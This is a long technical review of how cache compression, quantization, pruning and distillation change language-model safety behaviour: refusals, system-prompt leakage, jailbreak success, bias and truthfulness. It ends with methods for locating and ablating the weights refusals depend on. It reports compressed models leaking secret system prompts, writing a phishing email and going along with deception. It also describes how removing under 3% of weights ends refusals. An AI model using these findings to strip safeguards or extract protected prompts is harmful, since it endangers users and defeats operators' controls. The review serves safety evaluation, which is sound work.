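The paper's headline speed-up of 2.06× therefore comes with a loss of 5.6 points, while a speed-up of 1.56× causes no measurable loss. At 80% compression, accuracy in a separate run fell from 80.8% to 40.6%. Longer windows help preserve accuracy. With 32 sink tokens and 128 recent ones, the model kept 80.4% accuracy at 60% compression.

The limit follows from the memory that each request needs. If s is the share of compressed heads, W the number of tokens they keep and L the length of the sequence, the average head stores (1 − s)L + sW tokens instead of L. The same memory then holds more requests by a factor of

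1 / ((1 − s) + sW/L)

The limits in the table imply sequences of roughly 3,000 tokens, so with W = 80 the second term hardly matters. Even for an endless sequence, compressing 60% of the heads could give at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5×.

This speed-up comes from serving more people at once. A 3,000-token conversation has a cache of only about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes of weights, so a single user would barely notice a speed-up. At 100,000 tokens, a single user would benefit too.

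How many heads an operator can compress also depends on the task. Across eight benchmarks and three models, the share of compressed heads that Du and colleagues call near-lossless ranged from 20% to 60%. Some of the higher figures mean little. One model scored about 13% on multiple-choice law questions with or without compression, which is close to guessing, so compression could hardly lower its score. Operators usually can't tell in advance what users will ask, so the low end of the range is more relevant.

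### Role, trial and attention scores

In RLKV, Du and colleagues define a reasoning-critical head as one whose compression significantly harms reasoning. This measures how important a head is to a chosen task, so it doesn't establish what the head does. The evidence for DuoAttention's retrieval heads is similar but comes from a different task.

The choice of task seems to matter. In two of the three models, compressing the highest-ranked heads first reduced accuracy much faster with RLKV's ranking than with DuoAttention's or a random one. Compressing retrieval heads mostly made the model keep reasoning until it ran out of space, while compressing RLKV's heads made it repeat itself or give wrong answers. This is some evidence that the two methods find heads with different functions.

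KVzip, another baseline, chooses heads by their attention scores, so comparing against it helps separate the effect of knowing a head's role from that of simpler measurements. The group tested all three methods on 400 reasoning questions with contexts of about 70,000 tokens, compressing 60% of the heads.

| Model | Full cache | RLKV | DuoAttention | KVzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 49.25% | 45.25% | 35.25% | 36.0% |
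| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 70.25% | 58.25% | 55.5% | 53.0% |

DuoAttention, built to find retrieval heads, did about as well as KVzip. RLKV, which learned its gates from the model's success at reasoning, did clearly better on Llama. Most of its advantage therefore probably comes from testing heads on reasoning problems. But RLKV's design came from the interpretability findings. Without them, there would be little reason to think that a window of sinks and recent tokens is enough for most heads.

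Attention scores can also set a separate cache budget for each head on each prompt, without any training. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the last 32 tokens of the prompt attend to each earlier token, and takes the highest score in each head. A high maximum suggests that a few tokens receive most of the attention, so the head needs little cache. Every head gets a minimum budget, and the method divides the rest in proportion to one over the maximum. Suppose two heads share 192 places and have maximum scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Each gets a minimum of 19. The remaining 154 places are divided using weights of 2 and 10, so the first head gets 44 places in total and the second gets 148.

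ChampionKV usually improved on SnapKV, which gives every head the same budget. Its advantage over Ada-KV, an older method that ranks tokens across all the heads in a layer, is much less clear. On a 70-billion-weight Llama with 512 places per head, ChampionKV averaged 47.61 on a set of long-document tasks and Ada-KV averaged 47.50. Ada-KV did better at smaller budgets on that model, and at most budgets on two smaller models. Chen, Guo and colleagues didn't compare ChampionKV with DuoAttention or RLKV, so we can't tell from their results whether a fixed list of important heads works better than a budget that adapts to the prompt.

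Redundancy between heads can also be used to save memory, but the trade-off is worse. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a head's keys can often be reconstructed from those of a few other heads with simple linear formulas. With five reference heads, the formulas explained an average of 76% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's keys. In an untrained model, one head explained less than 5% of the variation in another, so the redundancy must come from training. Storing only the reference heads halves the cache, but average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 4.5 points on Falcon3-10B, 5.5 on Qwen3-32B and 9.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing keys did much less harm than reconstructing values.

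### Instructions that drop out of the cache

Operators usually put their restrictions in a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The same text recurs in every request, so compressing its cache is tempting. Chen, Geh and colleagues tested this on system prompts that contained both a task and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. They compressed only the system prompt, using five eviction policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and then asked the models to repeat their instructions.

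When the secrecy instruction came first, both models generally kept following the task even at high compression, but they began to reveal the system prompt. Leakage rose with compression, then fell at very high compression because the models no longer had enough of the text to repeat. An operator who checked only whether the model still followed the task would have missed the leak.

The cause was partly the order of the instructions. StreamingLLM and SnapKV deleted far more of the secrecy instruction than of the task that came after it. When the task came first, the models followed it less well. But deleting both instructions at similar rates isn't enough to prevent leaks. K-Norm, which ranks tokens by the size of their keys, did this and still leaked, apparently because it kept the wrong tokens within each instruction.

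Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two repairs. One forces the cache to keep chosen words, such as the command not to disclose. The other, fair eviction, divides the cache between instructions in proportion to their length. In a 200-token cache, a 100-token restriction would keep 50 tokens and a 300-token task would keep 150. They scored both repairs by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama3, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 and SnapKV by 0.05, but H2O by only 0.006, which is within the error. Neither repair requires knowing what the heads do, but someone has to mark which words belong to which instruction.

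### What happens to refusals

Few researchers have tested refusals under cache eviction, and the tests below all used models with at most 8 billion weights. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler before each of 200 harmful requests, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. On Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when they counted stock refusal phrases, but measured with a trained classifier it was 99.0% before eviction and 99.5% after. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed. In most of these, the model still declined but no longer used the usual phrases.

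On another 200 prompts, from the standard HarmBench collection, the classifier did find a drop in refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%. This was also a fairly mild test. The model had processed the whole prompt before the eviction, and the request stayed in the cache because it came last. *Semantic Integrity Matters* suggests that compression weakens safeguards by breaking up key phrases in the system prompt. But the change in wording here also occurred when Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed the system prompt, so that can't be the whole explanation for it.

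Jailbreaks may be more of a problem. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested FastKV, which from a middle layer onward processes only the tokens with the highest attention scores, in this case a quarter of them. Jailbreaks written by another model succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 29.9% of the time with the full cache and 63.2% with FastKV. However, Ni and Lao counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the same measure that was misleading in the previous experiment, so some of the increase could be refusals in different words.

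Ni and Lao's remedy uses an idea from interpretability, the refusal direction. They compute a version of it from the keys in one layer, and lower a token's score if its key points towards harmful requests. With a moderate penalty, jailbreak success fell from 68% to 13%, and average performance on long-document tasks fell by about one point. With a very large penalty, jailbreak success rose to 78%. It isn't clear why the remedy works. Ni and Lao suggest that compression helps jailbreaks by deleting the harmful words that would have triggered a refusal, but their penalty makes such words more likely to be deleted. They didn't check whether the penalty makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

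Storing the cache with fewer bits can do more damage than eviction did in these tests. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how many of a model's original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, the figure was 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's perplexity had already risen very sharply at 6 bits, so ordinary tests would have revealed the problem, but Mistral's rose by only 3%. A common 8-bit format in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, also turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance.

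To find the vulnerable layers, Xu and colleagues quantized one layer at a time and counted lost refusals. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%, whereas protecting two layers chosen by attention scores left it at 88.9%. Here too, testing the behaviour directly worked better than using attention scores. The paper gives the extra memory as 7%, but that is the share of layers protected. With two of 28 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the cache would be about 21% larger than a uniform 4-bit one.

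The methods that sort heads by role have had even less scrutiny. None of the benchmarks that Du and colleagues used for RLKV requires a refusal, and they trained the gates only on mathematics problems. A head that connects a user's request to a restriction several thousand tokens earlier would not increase the reward on those problems, so training could close its gate. The head would then keep only the first 16 tokens of the system prompt. Rewarding refusals as well as correct answers might prevent this.

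## How compression changes refusals, bias and truthfulness

Storing the key-value cache with fewer bits removed most refusals in one model and hardly any in another. Compressing the weights has similarly uneven effects. In the experiments below, nobody tried to preserve safety behaviour. Mild quantization mostly changed refusals little, but some 4-bit models lost most of their refusals with no loss of measured quality. Pruning half the weights made one model much more likely to give stereotyped answers but hardly affected two others.

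### Lost refusals behind stable quality scores

Kadadekar tested whether good results on quality checks are a reliable sign that a quantized model's safety is intact, as developers often assume. The single-author preprint covers six models with 1 to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Most are GGUF files, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. These range from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (nominally 2 bits). Eleven are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

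Kadadekar tested each combination on 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. The safety prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ). Kadadekar compared each compressed model with its 16-bit original or, if that was missing, with the least compressed version available.

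Nine combinations met the hidden-danger rule (quality within 2 points, refusals down by at least 10). A tenth missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
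| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models are on this list. Two others, both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality along with safety, so a quality check would have caught them. Only three of the 34 compressed GGUF files are on the list, all at the two lowest bit levels. At Q5_K_M (about 5 bits) and above, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.73 points when a judge model labelled the answers. The same was true at Q4_K_M, although one of the six files at that level failed other safety checks. AWQ and GPTQ use about as many bits as Q4_K_M, so bit count can't explain why they did so much worse.

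One possible explanation is a difference in software. Llama-3.2-1B's answer quality appears to have risen by more than 8 points after its weights were rounded, and rounding alone is unlikely to have caused that. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ models in others. If the baseline ran in the GGUF program, differences in prompt formatting could have changed both answer quality and refusals. The largest losses in the table may therefore overstate the damage from quantization.

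The results also depend on how the answers are labelled. Kadadekar had a second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and reportedly none of the ten cases changed category. But by the first judge's labels, no refusal rate at the Q3_K_S level moved by more than 8.18 points, so the Llama model at that level shouldn't meet the 10-point rule. The AWQ and GPTQ results depend less on the labelling, since the first judge's labels still show losses of up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

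Kadadekar also calculated how quality and safety correlated across formats within each of six models. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. We would expect nearly the same result by chance. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the six models would have mixed signs 97% of the time, or for about 35 of the 36 pairs. The result gives no reason to trust quality as a guide to safety, but it doesn't show that the relationship really reverses from one model to another.

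### Internal measurements that missed the failures

If a model's refusals depend on its refusal direction, quantization might cause failures by changing that direction. Kadadekar compared the direction r in each original with the direction r′ in its AWQ and GPTQ versions, using cosine similarity:

cos(r, r′) = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

The cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after compression is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed above 0.97 in every compressed model, which corresponds to an angle of less than 15 degrees. Even the model whose refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points had almost the same refusal direction as before.

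However, cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose harmful requests score 10 along the refusal direction, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses anything above 7. If quantization lowers the harmful score to 6, the model stops refusing, but the difference between the two averages points the same way, so the cosine is still 1. Kadadekar suggests testing the length next. The damage could also be in later weights, which turn a high score into a refusal.

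Three other internal measurements did no better. Neither the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in its confidence separated the dangerous cases from the rest. Kadadekar also found that the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was just as true of models that kept refusing.

The study included eleven compressed models, too few to detect anything but a strong pattern, and it didn't test a trained probe. So it doesn't rule out a useful internal check, but a developer shouldn't approve a compressed model just because its refusal direction looks intact.

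### A screen based on how refusals begin

The wording of refusals was a better guide. A model usually opens its refusals in a few standard ways. In the models that lost refusals, the openings became more varied and the refusals longer. Kadadekar turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature of the refusals from the original model, scaled from 0 for the smallest change in the study to 1 for the largest. The four features are the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal. The weights w are larger for features whose changes correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

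In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 0.335, the proportion of distinct openings rose by 0.405, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Together, these changes gave a score of 0.43. Kadadekar sends every model that scores 0.10 or more for full safety testing. At that cutoff, the screen flagged all ten cases in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed models.

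A rule based only on the format's name would have done almost as well as the screen. Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K model also catches all ten cases and clears 22 models. Both the rule and the screen benefit from hindsight, since Kadadekar fitted the screen's weights to the same 45 models. The screen still caught all ten cases when Kadadekar refitted the weights with each model left out in turn, but Kadadekar had already used all the results to choose the features and cutoffs.

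Anyone using the screen elsewhere would have to recalibrate it, because its scale depends on the largest changes in this study. Models also differ in how varied their refusals are before compression. On one public set of jailbreak prompts, Llama-2-7B-chat opened all 79 of its refusals with the same phrase, so even a harmless change in style could look large. Kadadekar advises recalculating the screen's weights and ranges for a different family of judge models, models above about 13 billion parameters, and conversations that have several turns or aren't in English. The screen also needs the compressed model's answers to harmful requests, so it mainly saves the work of labelling those answers.

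### Safety, truthfulness and fairness in larger comparisons

*UniComp* compares pruning, quantization and distillation on the same 30 reliability datasets. The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original model's, so a figure above 100 is an improvement. Each cell lists safety, truthfulness and fairness in that order.

| Compression | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
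| Quantization: AWQ, 4-bit | 98 / 91 / 68 | 93 / 93 / 103 |
| Quantization: GPTQ, 4-bit | 84 / 93 / 77 | 87 / 94 / 72 |
| Quantization: SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 102 / 91 / 70 | 96 / 95 / 67 |
| Pruning: Wanda, 50% | 101 / 89 / 85 | 77 / 94 / 58 |
| Pruning: SparseGPT, 50% | 101 / 92 / 71 | 78 / 97 / 67 |
| Pruning: Wanda, 2:4 | 96 / 56 / 94 | 89 / 87 / 75 |
| Distillation: Minitron-Depth | 86 / 71 / 69 | – |
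| Distillation: Minitron-Width | 84 / 54 / 75 | – |
| Distillation: Low-Rank Clone | – | 72 / 96 / 124 |

Of the three quantization methods, GPTQ reduced safety the most on both Llama and Qwen. Truthfulness fell by 5 to 9% in all six combinations of method and model. Fairness was the least predictable. With AWQ, Llama kept 98% of its safety score but only 68% of its fairness score, while Qwen kept all of its fairness score.

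The safety score can stay high even when a model refuses less misuse, because it averages refusal of misuse, correct handling of harmless requests that look dangerous, and resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose that a compressed model refuses 70% of misuse requests instead of 90%, answers 80% of the harmless ones instead of 60%, and resists jailbreaks as well as before. Its three scores are 78%, 133% and 100% of the original model's, an average of 104%, although its refusal rate for misuse has dropped by 20 percentage points. The scores of 101 and 102 in the table could therefore come from a model that has just become more willing to answer.

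In *UniComp*, compressed models that retained more of their performance tended to be more truthful but no safer. Across 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between performance and safety was −0.04, while the correlations for truthfulness, robustness and ethics were between 0.73 and 0.90. The link with truthfulness makes sense if answering truthfully and answering well require much the same knowledge. A performance check can therefore give some warning of lost truthfulness even when it misses lost refusals.

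### When the compressed model stops making sense

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared three quantized versions of Qwen3-4B with the 16-bit original, using 300 prompts per test. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model fulfils unsafe requests, and DeceptionBench measures how often it goes along with deception. Lower scores are better on both. InFoBench measures how well a model follows clear instructions.

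| Version | Unsafe requests fulfilled | Deception | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.67% | 42.67% | 83.33% |
| INT8 | 13.33% | 47.00% | 80.33% |
| AWQ | 11.00% | 45.33% | 77.67% |
| INT4 | 19.00% | 53.67% | 82.33% |

The INT8 and AWQ versions were slightly safer than the original on unsafe requests. INT4 was worse, but by only 13 of the 300 prompts, and Agnihotri and colleagues didn't repeat the runs or estimate the uncertainty. The 11-point rise in deception is harder to attribute to chance. The model still followed instructions about as well as before, so a test of instruction-following would have missed the rise. Agnihotri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can search for added text that makes the INT4 version comply more often than the original.

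Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by less than 1.2 points in all three versions. But the researchers only compared the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers, which can miss a complete breakdown in the model's writing. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, for example, INT4 raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.9% to 48.8%, while the share of very repetitive answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 3% to 42%.

Broken text can also make a model look less safe than it is. Quantizing Qwen3-1.7B to INT4 raised the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled from 57% to 78%. But if 42% of its answers were repetitive, at most 58% were coherent, so the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled coherently might not have increased. The model answered one request for an insult by repeating that it was not "insinuating" anything. A judge looking for refusals could count this as compliance, although it contains no insult.

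Conversely, a toxicity test could wrongly count the same answer as good behaviour. Low toxicity is only reassuring if the model can still write coherently. INT4 also cut Qwen3-1.7B's score on a programming test from 41% to 9%, so an ordinary quality check would have revealed the problem in this case.

### Pruning and stereotypes

Pruning can make a model more biased while its perplexity hardly changes, although the best evidence comes from one model. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "unknown", and one of the other two options fits a stereotype. A model that guesses at random picks the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

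The researchers pruned each model using three methods (random, magnitude and Wanda) at sparsities from 10% to 70%, and asked every question five times. The table shows perplexity, then the share of stereotyped answers, for Wanda.

| Model | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.94 / 6.5% | 13.10 / 6.5% | 67.71 / 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 / 28.2% | 4.52 / 51.9% | 7.12 / 40.5% |
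| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44 / 14.9% | 5.66 / 14.4% | 19.40 / 38.1% |

Mistral at 50% sparsity is the clearest case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but it chose the stereotype more than half the time, well above chance. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active on ordinary text and removes those that help a model detect when it lacks the answer. That fits how Wanda works, but they didn't test it by looking for such weights.

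The paper calls the general pattern a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves fluency causes the most bias. Results for the other two models don't support this at 50% sparsity. Wanda left the share of stereotyped answers almost unchanged in both, whereas magnitude pruning pushed Phi's share to about a third in every category.

The paper reports that pruning with Wanda to 70% sparsity produced new biases in 47–59% of the questions that a model had previously answered without bias. Much of this could be guessing. The pruned Gemma model chose the stereotype 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, about what random choice among three answers would produce. A question counted as newly biased if the model chose the stereotype in any of five attempts. A model that guesses would meet this criterion between 33% of the time, if it always repeats the same guess, and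 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of the time, if each guess is independent. Gemma's figure of 59% falls within this range. Its perplexity was also more than seven times the original model's, so it was clearly broken.

*UniComp* provides more evidence that the effect depends on the model. Pruning half the weights with Wanda reduced accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ from 79% to 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 83% to 79% for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, Llama kept its full safety score, while Qwen lost almost a quarter of its score. Neither model was consistently more robust, so a test of bias can't replace a test of refusals.

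Less is known about structured pruning. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The models often stayed about as accurate while their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This could matter for truthfulness, because a wrong answer does more harm when the model seems sure of it. The researchers didn't test refusals or bias.

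### Distillation

A student model can relearn through distillation what compression removed, but only if the training text contains it. The two Minitron models in *UniComp* are Llama-3.1-8B cut to half its size and then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. One kept 92% of the original's knowledge score but only 86% of its safety score and 71% of its truthfulness score. The other kept 95%, 84% and 54%. Low-Rank Clone, a 4-billion-weight student of Qwen-2.5-7B, kept 96% of its teacher's truthfulness score and 72% of its safety score, and scored 24% higher than its teacher on fairness.

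With only three students, it's hard to say how much of this is due to distillation itself. The Minitron models lost half their structure before training began, and the two methods used different teachers and different amounts of text.

### Answer flips

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose compression turns L refusals into compliant answers and G compliant answers into refusals. Then L + G answers have flipped, but the number of refusals has changed by G − L, which is zero if the two kinds of flip are equally common.

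Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, counted flips between refusing and complying in six models small enough to run on local devices. They gave each model 100 harmful requests before and after compression. In one example, from a seventh model, the original refused to write a phishing email aimed at bank customers and the 4-bit version wrote it. They report total flips and lost refusals, and the difference is the number of gained refusals. The results for 4-bit quantization were as follows.

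| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Li and colleagues' refusal rates don't support their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". They also tested 8-bit quantization and magnitude pruning at 10% and 20% sparsity. Across all 24 combinations, the refusal rate rose in twelve, fell in six and stayed the same in six, and the largest fall was 5 points. Still, 18 of Mistral's 100 answers flipped at 4 bits without changing its refusal rate.

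Some of these flips are probably changes in wording. Li and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". A model that gave the requested instructions and added that they were dangerous would count as refusing. If the compressed model gave the same instructions without the warning, that would count as a lost refusal.

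Flips also occur in tests of bias and accuracy. After Wanda pruned half of Phi-3.5-mini's weights, about 800 questions that the model had always answered without bias received at least one stereotyped answer, yet the model's overall share of stereotyped answers fell slightly. Rath and Maliakkal also cite two studies of quantization. Dutta and colleagues found that 5–13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with almost no change in the average.

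Many flips are unsurprising, because a tiny rounding error can decide the answer when a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply. Hua and colleagues found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. A flip on a borderline request may do little harm, but the average would also stay the same if a model began to refuse mild requests and comply with the same number of dangerous ones. The average can also hide a change that affects one group of people, and Hua and colleagues found differences of up to 18.6% between demographic groups. An operator can find such changes only by comparing the original and compressed models' answers prompt by prompt.

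### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement concerns Llama-3.2-1B. After 4-bit quantization, its refusal rate fell by 62 to 68 points in Kadadekar's study but rose by 11 points in the study by Li and colleagues. Model size and the number of bits can't explain the difference. The quantization method might, because AWQ and GPTQ use calibration text and Li and colleagues' 4-bit format does not. But Li and colleagues also ran the original and compressed models in the same software with the official prompt format, so the difference in software is another plausible cause. Running the original, AWQ and GPTQ versions in one program would help settle the question.

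The two studies agree more closely on larger models. Qwen2.5-7B isn't among the AWQ and GPTQ failures in the first study, and its refusal rate didn't change at 4 bits in the second. Mistral-7B lost 12 to 16 points in one study and none in the other, a much smaller gap than for Llama-3.2-1B.

Larger models seem to be more robust within a family. At 4 bits, 21 of 100 answers flipped in Llama-3.2-1B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B produced broken text at a setting where Qwen3-4B mostly didn't. But size is a poor guide to robustness across families. Only 5 answers flipped in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 18 in the larger Mistral-7B.

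The choice of judge can change a model's measured safety more than compression does. Agnihotri and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench twice, with different judges and slightly different prompts. It fulfilled 15% of the unsafe requests according to one judge and 36% according to the other. The INT4 version fulfilled 19% and 44%, so both judges rated it less safe than the original, but the increase was twice as large with the second. With such large differences between test setups, comparing absolute rates from different studies is close to meaningless.

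None of these safety tests used a model with more than 9 billion weights. *UniComp* tested the performance of models with up to 70 billion weights and found that larger ones generally lost less performance when compressed. But in its smaller models, performance didn't predict safety, so we can't tell from this whether a 70-billion-weight model would keep its refusals.

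## Finding the weights that refusals depend on and testing the finding

A behavioural test can show that a compressed model has lost refusals, but not which of the missing or altered weights caused the loss. To protect those weights in advance, a developer first has to find them. The usual method compares importance scores on refusals with importance scores on ordinary tasks. It returns a list of weights for any model, even if refusals don't depend on them, so most of the work is testing whether they do.

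### Subtracting one list from another

Contrastive localisation scores every weight twice, once on text in which the model refuses harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. It then takes the weights that rank high on the first list but not on the second:

S = S_refusal − S_ordinary

In the four-weight example, weights 2 and 4 have the highest Wanda scores on harmful requests, and weights 2 and 3 have the highest on ordinary text. The set difference {2, 4} − {2, 3} is {4}.

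The subtraction is necessary because most of the processing behind a refusal is not specific to refusing. The model has to interpret the request, detect the harm in it and produce a grammatical reply. Weight 2 contributes to refusals, but it contributes just as much to everything else, so calibrating on any sensible text will protect it. Compression is likely to remove weight 4 instead.

A second version of the method identifies directions instead of single weights. A weight matrix produces thousands of output numbers for each token, but on any one kind of text, most of the variation lies along a few combinations of them. Each combination corresponds to one "rank" of the matrix. The method finds the combinations that matter most when the model refuses, then keeps only the part of them at right angles to the combinations used in ordinary tasks. This version can detect a behaviour that is spread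 over many weights, none of which would score high alone.

### Three per cent of Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-2-chat in 2024. When they removed the contrastive set, less than 3% of the weights, the 7-billion-weight model almost entirely stopped refusing. Its mean accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks also eliminated most of its refusals. The 3% is a share of individual weights, which the paper calls "neurons".

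Without the subtraction, removing the weights that scored highest on refusals still ended the refusals, but mean accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four. The model had therefore lost its general ability along with its refusals. The group counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliant, so even nonsense counted as a lost refusal. A localisation result is therefore weak evidence unless general ability is measured as well.

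Probes also did worse than the contrastive scores. The group trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and the probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 0.95 accuracy. But at any given level of accuracy retained by the model, removing the heads with the best probes eliminated fewer refusals than removing the contrastive set. More than 500 heads carry the same information, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that the model uses that head to refuse.

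The experiments covered only the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, because few openly available models had strong safety training at the time. Removing a small set of weights was enough to stop refusals, but there may be other sets with the same effect.

### Whether refusal has a fixed place

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful requests should identify the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the scoring with ten collections, producing a list of top-scoring weights for each. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights on all ten lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 1. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the top 1% of weights by SNIP score had an overlap of 0.29. The overlap fell to 0.18 after they removed the weights that mattered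 most on ordinary tasks.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a single list can take a weight out of the intersection. Suppose every list shares a fraction c of its weights with all the others, and the rest appear on no other list. The overlap is then

c / (c + 10(1 − c))

which is about 0.29 when c is 0.8. At the other extreme, c would be 0.29. The ten lists could therefore have anywhere from 29% to 80% of their weights in common. That still leaves at least a fifth of each list dependent on the choice of requests.

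Wanda's lists looked more consistent, with overlaps of 0.55 to 0.72 across four models, but the subtraction reduced these overlaps to between 0.25 and 0.37. Much of the agreement was probably unrelated to refusals. A weight's size counts towards its Wanda score regardless of the requests, so large weights tend to appear on every list.

Refusal circuits also vary when the model and the data stay the same. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave every row of the MLP weight matrices a switch. They trained the switches so that the rows left on would produce refusals by themselves, the model without them would comply with harmful requests, and as few rows as possible would stay on. The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the rows in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The original models, mostly versions without safety training, refused between 16% and 48% of a new set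 of harmful requests. The circuits alone refused all of them, and the models without their circuits refused none.

A perfect refusal rate is limited evidence because the training objective contained no harmless requests, so a circuit could satisfy it by refusing everything, without recognising harm. The ablation is better evidence that refusals depend on the circuit, since switching it off made the models comply much more often than switching off the same number of random rows did.

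When the group ran the search several times on one model, the circuits had an average Jaccard index (the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in either) of only 0.26. At that level of overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their rows, while random sets of this size would share less than 1%. The circuits therefore overlap far more than chance would produce, but the search doesn't find the same circuit each time.

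Removing one circuit can end all refusals, even if other circuits could also produce them, when the circuits share a component. Suppose one circuit consists of components 1, 2 and 3 and another of 1, 4 and 5. Either can produce a refusal on its own, but removing the first also disables the second because both need component 1. In a real model, the shared rows could be such components. They could also just be rows that the model needs to write any sentence, as Yu and colleagues suspect.

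Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and they conclude that refusal circuits are unstable during training. Some of the drift may come from the search itself, because there are many acceptable circuits and repeated searches could move from one to another even if the model didn't change. Running the same chain of searches on a single checkpoint would show how much drift the search causes.

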